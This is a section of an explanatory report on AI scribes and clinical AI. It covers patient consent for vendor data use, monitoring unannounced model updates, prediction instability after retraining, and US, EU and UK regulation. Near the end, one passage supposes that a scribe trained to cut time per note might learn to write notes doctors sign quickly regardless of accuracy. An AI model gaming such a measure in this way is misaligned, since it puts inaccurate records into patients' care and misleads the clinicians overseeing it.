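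The researchers also added a possible diagnosis that wasn't in the patient's record. It reappeared in the main model's summary in 16% to 25% of cases, nearly always still described as possible. The overall quality scores didn't reveal it. A clinician reviewed 24 of the added diagnoses and considered only 14 unsupported. Seven of those 14 carried over into the summary, and five of the seven seemed likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

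### What vendors keep and what patients agree to

Vendors differ in what they do with recordings and notes, and their statements can be narrower than they sound. iScribe's *Website FAQ* says that the company doesn't use data to train "any public large language models", but that it does use recordings for quality assurance and to understand customers' preferences. Jeong and colleagues analysed drafts and edits from a commercial scribe, which shows that such data are available for research. They used a public hospital dataset for their training experiment, so it isn't evidence that Abridge trains its product on customers' edits.

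*HIPAA Compliance Risks with AI Scribes in Health Care*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner, describes contracts that let vendors train models on identifiable patient data without proper authorisation under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, but doesn't say how common they are. One of the firm's lawyers told HealthLeaders that data rights and patient consent are the two main areas where health systems make mistakes with scribes. HIPAA's restrictions don't apply to properly de-identified data, so a vendor may be able to train on it without asking each patient.

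Patients are usually told that the tool will draft a note, but not whether their data will be used for training. Under the model script in CTRC's *Ambient Listening AI Scribe Consent Guide* (2026), written for California clinics, patients give permission to record the conversation so that the tool can draft a note. According to the guide, spoken consent is sufficient if the recording is only for documentation, treatment or health care operations. A patient who agrees to a recording on these terms has not knowingly agreed to help develop a product.

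Many patients might refuse to let their data be used for training if asked. In *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025) surveyed 103 patients in New York and found that fewer consented after a fuller explanation. About three quarters were comfortable with their doctor using a scribe, but 59.2% did not want the vendor to have their data. That question covered more than training, and most scribes can't work without sending data to the vendor. The respondents were also mostly young and well educated, so the percentages may not apply to other patients. One doctor in the study was uncomfortable on learning that transcripts could be stored for up to a year and studied to improve the product.

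NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* allows clinicians to rely on implied consent when a scribe supports a patient's own care, provided they tell the patient and respect any objection. The guidance doesn't cover training new AI products, which has different requirements. Under the guidance, organisations should ensure that suppliers use patient data only for that patient's care.

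It also says organisations could delete the recording and transcript once a clinician has approved the note, unless they need them to monitor the tool. Deletion protects privacy, but a developer who later trained on the note would have to rely on the clinician's approval as evidence that it was accurate. Keeping recordings for a small sample of patients who had explicitly agreed would allow some checking without storing everyone's conversations. He and colleagues also recommend permanently labelling AI-generated text in the record, so developers can at least tell which notes need checking.

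## Tools that change after installation: monitoring and regulation

During the University of Wisconsin's 24-week trial of Abridge, the vendor controlled the software and could update it without telling the hospital. Afshar and Baumann point out that nothing guaranteed the scribe would work the same way in week 15 as in week 2.

An unannounced update can make a trial's result misleading even if it improves the product. Suppose one version saves 10 minutes a day and its replacement, released halfway through, saves 20. The trial might report a saving of about 15 minutes, which describes neither version. In a stepped-wedge trial, the result would lean towards the later version because more clinicians have the scribe by then. An update that made the scribe worse could also put errors into patients' records before anyone noticed.

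### How Wisconsin looked for sudden changes

Afshar and Baumann's rule was "If you can't control it, (try to) track it". *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* describes how the team tracked time-in-note, after-hours EHR time and the share of notes written with the scribe. Every two weeks, the team compared the first two weeks of the latest month of data with the last two. It then used difference-in-differences to compare clinicians who had the scribe with those still waiting for it.

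In an invented example, a new version of the scribe arrives in the middle of the month:

| Minutes in notes per day | First two weeks | Last two weeks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians with the scribe | 100 | 118 | +18 |
| Clinicians still waiting | 122 | 126 | +4 |

If the 14-minute difference has a standard error of 4 minutes, chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 2,000 tests (P = 0.0005). But testing three measures in each of 13 overlapping months makes 39 tests, and at the usual 5% threshold about two of them would raise a false alarm. The team therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each P value by the number of tests. The corrected P value is about 0.02, still below 0.05, so the system raises a flag.

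The flag doesn't show the cause, so staff would have to find out whether the vendor had released an update, the hospital had changed the EHR or a clinic had reorganised its work. In this example, they might find that the drafts had become longer.

### What the monitoring missed

The system faced a real problem before the trial, while 20 clinicians were trying the scribe. UW Health had simplified its note template and removed an automatic list of the visit's diagnoses, expecting to rely on the AI-written assessment instead. Diagnosis coding accuracy fell from 79% to 35%. Some notes described conditions that were missing from the visit diagnoses. Other visits listed diagnoses that the note didn't support, and insurers could refuse to pay for those. Accuracy recovered to 80% after the team restored the automatic list and retrained the users.

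A manual review of 797 visits revealed the problem. The three monitored measures gave no clear sign of it:

| Change around the new template | Estimate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Time-in-note, hours per day | +0.43 (−0.05 to +0.91) |
| After-hours EHR time, hours per day | +0.33 (−1.18 to +1.89) |
| Use of the scribe, percentage points | −6.8 (−18.5 to +4.8) |

All three intervals include zero, so none of these changes would have raised a flag. The interval for time-in-note also allows a rough estimate of how large a change would have been enough. Its width implies a standard error of about 0.245 hours, and with 39 tests a result must be about 3.2 standard errors from zero:

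smallest change that raises a flag ≈ 3.2 × 0.245 hours ≈ 47 minutes a day

In the trial, Abridge saved about 22 minutes a day. With 66 clinicians instead of 20, the smallest detectable change might fall to about 26 minutes, if precision improved in line with the number of clinicians. An update could therefore have eliminated the entire time saving undetected.

Gradual changes are harder still to detect, because each test covers only a month. If the time needed to correct drafts grew by three minutes a day each month, no single comparison would look alarming, but after a year clinicians would be spending 36 more minutes a day on corrections. Once every clinician has the scribe, there is also no waiting group to help distinguish a software problem from a busy season. Some harmful updates would even look like improvements. For example, a version that left out more of the conversation would produce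 shorter drafts, which clinicians could read and sign faster.

Rare errors would barely affect these measures. Suppose that an update doubles the rate of wrong drug doses from 1 to 2 in every 1,000 notes. If each extra error takes two minutes to correct, average time-in-note rises by about a tenth of a second. Reviewers who read the notes could find the change, but with the formula used earlier for the Kenyan trial, an 80% chance of detecting it would require:

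notes per version = 7.84 × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.002 × 0.998) ÷ 0.001² ≈ 23,500

Clinicians in the Wisconsin trial wrote only about 27,000 notes with Abridge. Hospitals could reach that number sooner by pooling their reviews, provided they knew which version of the tool produced each note.

Wisconsin's professional coders spent 598 hours checking diagnoses by hand, so the team built an LLM tool to take over. Across 30,468 visits, the tool's scores for how well notes supported their diagnoses closely followed the coders' scores (a correlation of 0.97), but it found only 66% of the individual codes the coders had identified. It is therefore better at detecting a general decline than at finding a particular mistake. The tool runs on GPT-4o, an outside company's model, and a new version of that model could change the scores even if the scribe had stayed the same.

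### The same patient, a different prediction

An update can change the advice for many patients without changing a model's overall accuracy. Suppose the old version of a model misclassifies 200 of 1,000 patients. If the new version corrects 50 of those errors and makes 50 new ones, accuracy stays at 80%, but 100 patients get a different prediction.

*An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with data from 496 Americans under 20 who had type 1 diabetes. The models used readings from glucose monitors to predict weeks with more than three episodes of very high blood sugar, each lasting at least three hours. The researchers divided the patients into six groups by date and simulated retraining as each new group's data arrived.

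Each update flipped 0% to 7% of predictions between high risk and low risk. The study used logistic regression, the most stable of the four model types it compared, so predictions from other types might flip more often.

Predictions also depended on which of several equally good models a developer chose. Among models with nearly the best performance at the same stage of retraining, pairs disagreed on roughly 20% to 32% of predictions. Accuracy alone gives a developer little reason to prefer one of these models, but the choice can affect whether a particular child gets a warning.

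Unstable predictions, meaning that more than a fifth of the predictions flipped across the retrainings, were more common in some groups:

| Patients compared | Share with unstable predictions |
|---|---|
| Older and younger | 4.2% and 1.3% |
| Female and male | 5.2% and 4.2% |
| Lower and higher household income | 5.4% and 3.6% |
| Lower and higher parental education | 5.1% and 4.4% |

With fewer than 500 patients, a gap of one percentage point is only two or three people. Bilionis and colleagues found the same pattern in several of their four datasets, which makes it more credible, but the sizes of the gaps are uncertain. The models were also weak, averaging an AUC of about 0.65 with full retraining and about 0.6 without any. A weak model probably gives many patients a risk close to the cut-off, where a small change can flip the prediction, so a more accurate model might be more stable.

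Models retrained on all past data were more accurate and more consistent than those retrained only on the latest group. Withholding predictions for patients unlike those in the training data generally improved the remaining predictions, but children in poorer households went without predictions more often and so would get less help from the tool.

### Why an improvement can mislead clinicians

Clinicians who use a tool for months learn where it goes wrong, and an update can make that knowledge obsolete. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls part of this problem "update opacity", which arises when users can't understand how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour. Explaining each new recommendation doesn't solve it, because clinicians also need to know what has changed.

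Suppose that a scribe makes 100 serious errors in 1,000 drafts, 80 in drug doses and 20 in the patient's history. A doctor who has learned to check the doses catches 90% of those errors but only 20% of the others. After an update, the scribe makes only 80 errors, but 60 of them are in the history:

errors missed before = 80 × 10% + 20 × 80% = 24

errors missed after = 20 × 10% + 60 × 80% = 50

The new version makes 20% fewer errors, but twice as many reach the record until the doctor learns to check something else. If updates are frequent, the doctor may never catch up. A doctor who doesn't know that a weakness has been fixed may also keep rewriting a section that no longer needs it.

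Hatherley suggests three remedies. Clinicians would be given a "bi-factual" explanation of why the new version's answer for a patient differs from the old one's. Dynamic model reporting would update the documentation as the tool changes. Update compatibility means designing a new version to stay right on the cases the old one got right. In the earlier example with 1,000 patients, the old model was right for 800, and the new one is still right for 750 of them, or 94%. A developer could insist on a higher share, but might then have to reject a version that was more accurate overall.

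### Versions, not continuous learning

Clinical AI today changes mostly when developers release new versions. Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025) say in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* that developers typically freeze a model's parameters at release, and that there are few examples of even periodic updates. Bilionis and colleagues also note that few approved AI devices have any reported retraining after release.

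Scribes change more often, but the published accounts describe new versions, templates and bug fixes, not models that retrain themselves between clinics. The London sites, for example, received newer versions of TORTUS during the year. A vendor can still train its next version on clinicians' corrections, so the feedback loops described earlier can operate slowly even without continuous learning.

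A hospital may also need to monitor more than one supplier. Rosenthal and colleagues point out that many leading LLMs are available only through their developers' services, and customers can't alter the parameters. If a scribe company builds its product on one of these models, its draft notes may change when the company moves to a new version, even if its own software stays the same.

### Change plans in the United States and Europe

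In the United States, the rules depend on whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software as a medical device. In 2020, the FDA still required the algorithms in such devices to stay locked after approval, according to *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020). The agency had already proposed a more flexible system, which has since become the predetermined change control plan. In this plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A plan can cover automatic updates as well as manual ones, so US rules don't forbid continuous learning outright.

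Feng warns that a plan's tests can miss "bio-creep", a gradual decline that no single test detects. If a rule accepts any version that is at most one percentage point less accurate than the last, ten updates could lower a model's accuracy from 90% to 80% without breaking the rule. Comparing each version with the original as well would prevent this. Feng also developed an approval method that becomes stricter when updates perform badly and can make the model withhold predictions. But it needs the correct answer for every patient in the monitoring sample. This is easy to get if the model predicts hospital admission, but harder for a scribe, because someone has to compare each note with a recording.

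*Transforming medical device clinical trials with agentic AI*, which proposes a framework for Taiwan, recommends deciding before a tool goes live which thresholds should raise concern, what should trigger an adjustment, how to validate a major change and how to return to the previous version. A plan for returning to the previous version would be especially useful to a hospital that can detect a problem but can't repair the vendor's model.

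Many clinical tools don't need a change plan, because US law doesn't count them as devices. It excludes administrative software, so a scribe that only documents visits usually needs no FDA authorisation. It also excludes some decision support for clinicians, provided the software doesn't analyse medical images or signals and the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA used to treat decision support that gave a single recommendation, instead of several options, as a device. Under guidance it relaxed in January 2026, it doesn't intend to enforce device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the exclusion's other conditions.

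The condition about independent review is hard to apply to an LLM. A tool like AI Consult gives a reason with every alert, but that reason is also generated text and may not reflect how the model arrived at its advice. A clinician can usefully check whether the reason makes medical sense, but this does not show why the model raised the alert.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce the risk of biased outputs feeding back into later inputs. Under Article 43, a change doesn't require a new assessment if the developer specified it in advance and it was part of the original assessment. This rule is close to the American approach. Medical software is generally high-risk under the Act if it is a device that needs an independent assessment under EU device law, so these duties probably wouldn't apply to a purely administrative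 scribe.

The duties are not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, including medical devices. The existing device rules apply in the meantime.

### Which scribes count as devices in the UK

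In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) settled the status of most ambient scribes on 29 July 2026. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) bases the decision on a product's intended purpose, as the maker presents it in instructions, labels and advertising:

| What the product does | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes or summarises a visit for the clinician to check | No |
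| Drafts a letter or discharge summary from the visit and the existing record | No |
| Suggests codes for conditions that someone named aloud | No |
| Only summarises the visit, but the maker claims that it guides diagnosis | Yes |
| Offers optional "insights" that suggest diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
| Orders tests without a clinician's approval | Yes |

This changes the position of April 2025, when NHS England required any scribe that summarised consultations to have at least the lowest class of medical device status. The reasoning is that a summary records a conversation and isn't itself meant to diagnose or treat anyone, even if a doctor finds it useful. Hallucinations don't change this, because MHRA says that unintended outputs don't in themselves give a product a new purpose, although makers should design their products to behave consistently. A scribe therefore falls under device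 regulation if it is meant to offer diagnoses, but not merely because it sometimes invents one by mistake.

The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objects that similar products may face different rules because of how they are marketed, not how they work in practice. The MHRA's examples include two scribes with identical functions, but only the one with medical claims counts as a device. The college also worries that responsibility will fall on individual doctors and hospitals instead of being shared under device regulation. However, regulating every scribe as a device would have made small changes slower and more expensive. The lowest device class also doesn't require independent certification, so the old requirement may have offered less protection than its name suggests.

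Disclaimers don't keep a product out of regulation if its other claims or features have a medical purpose. This issue also arises outside Britain. Yesil (2026), in *AI Scribes Facing Strict Medical Device Rules*, reports that Australia's regulator examined 12 scribes and found that eight had functions that met its definition of a medical device. The suppliers had relied on standard disclaimers, and none had registered their product as a medical device.

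An update can also turn an unregulated scribe into a medical device, for example by adding suggested diagnoses. The MHRA tells makers to reconsider a product's regulatory status every time they change the product. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter sent jointly with the MHRA, tells hospitals to have their own process for reviewing new functions. It also asks for contracts that let hospitals monitor performance and manage changes, including updates to the AI model. A hospital with such a contract could demand notice of updates, which Wisconsin never had, but a hospital with a weaker contract may have to wait until renewal.

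These rules may change again. In September 2026, a national commission published 44 recommendations in MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), and the government accepted them all in October. *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026) says the recommendations support regulating a product throughout its life, in proportion to its risks. The MHRA is testing this approach in its AI Airlock, where companies try out new products under its supervision. Accepting the recommendations didn't change the law, so the 2002 device regulations still apply.

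### Should a tool learn from patients while they are being treated?

Rosenthal and colleagues argue that freezing a model and testing it once works poorly for LLMs. Even with fixed parameters, a tool's effects change as users learn better ways to prompt it or as the hospital redesigns the interface. A hospital may soon run many models that affect one another, which would make it impractical to test each one in isolation. They propose "dynamic deployment", in which a hospital treats the models, users and workflow as one system, measures its results continuously and keeps adjusting it.

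Rosenthal and colleagues compare dynamic deployment with adaptive drug trials. For more than 30 years, some of these trials have used each participant's results to help decide the next participant's treatment. Dynamic deployment could also take place within a trial with a control group. Rosenthal and colleagues consider note-writing a better candidate than reading medical images, which is a more predictable task. They say the risks may outweigh the benefits for surgical robots and systems that act without human supervision.

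The case for updating a model is strong when conditions change suddenly. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* cites a study of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in which a model updated after signs of harmful change outperformed a locked one during the COVID-19 pandemic. The reported AUC gain of 0.44 is hard to believe, because the model would have had to go from little better than guessing to almost perfect. The figure may be a percentage or a misprint, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size. In the simulations of emergency admissions described earlier, retraining every six months improved the AUC by only 0.018.

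The comparison with drug trials also has limits. A dose-finding trial usually adjusts one treatment in people who have agreed to take part, and its outcomes are fairly clear. Rosenthal and colleagues list average time per note as one signal an AI system could learn from. A scribe trained to reduce that time might learn to write notes that doctors sign quickly, whether or not the notes are accurate.

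Some ethicists argue that continuous learning is medical research and should have the same safeguards. Training the first version of a model on patients' data is research, they reason, so training it further on new patients is research too. The patient being treated would usually do just as well with a locked version, and the learning mainly benefits future patients and the manufacturer. The manufacturer also gains when more people use the tool, so it has a reason to encourage use even where the tool isn't needed. On this view, an ethics committee should review the learning, and patients should normally consent to it. An exception would be a device that learns only from one patient for that patient's own benefit, such as an implant that predicts seizures.

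Opponents of requiring consent for every improvement can argue that hospitals constantly learn from their patients and that the requirement could leave people with outdated tools. An ethics committee could waive or simplify consent where the risk is low. But a model trained on pooled data from many hospitals may improve on average while becoming less accurate for a small group of patients, which can make care worse for some of the people who contributed data.

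The two sides agree more than they seem to, because a dynamic deployment run as a controlled trial would already be research, with the usual oversight. They differ more clearly over systems that keep learning outside a trial, which Rosenthal and colleagues would also allow. The ethical argument doesn't depend on how fast a system learns. If using a patient's data to retrain a model overnight is research, it is hard to see why collecting the same data for a year to build the next version would not be.

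One compromise is to let a tool learn at a few clinics, with ethical review and suitable consent, then lock the improved version, test it and release it elsewhere. Patients at other clinics would get the improvements later, but would not be the first exposed to a mistake. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, suggests that hospitals could limit the burden of testing by monitoring a tool in routine use and using the results to decide when it needs another formal evaluation. Wisconsin's experience with the note template suggests that such monitoring would have to include the notes themselves, since the time clinicians spent on them gave little warning of problems.
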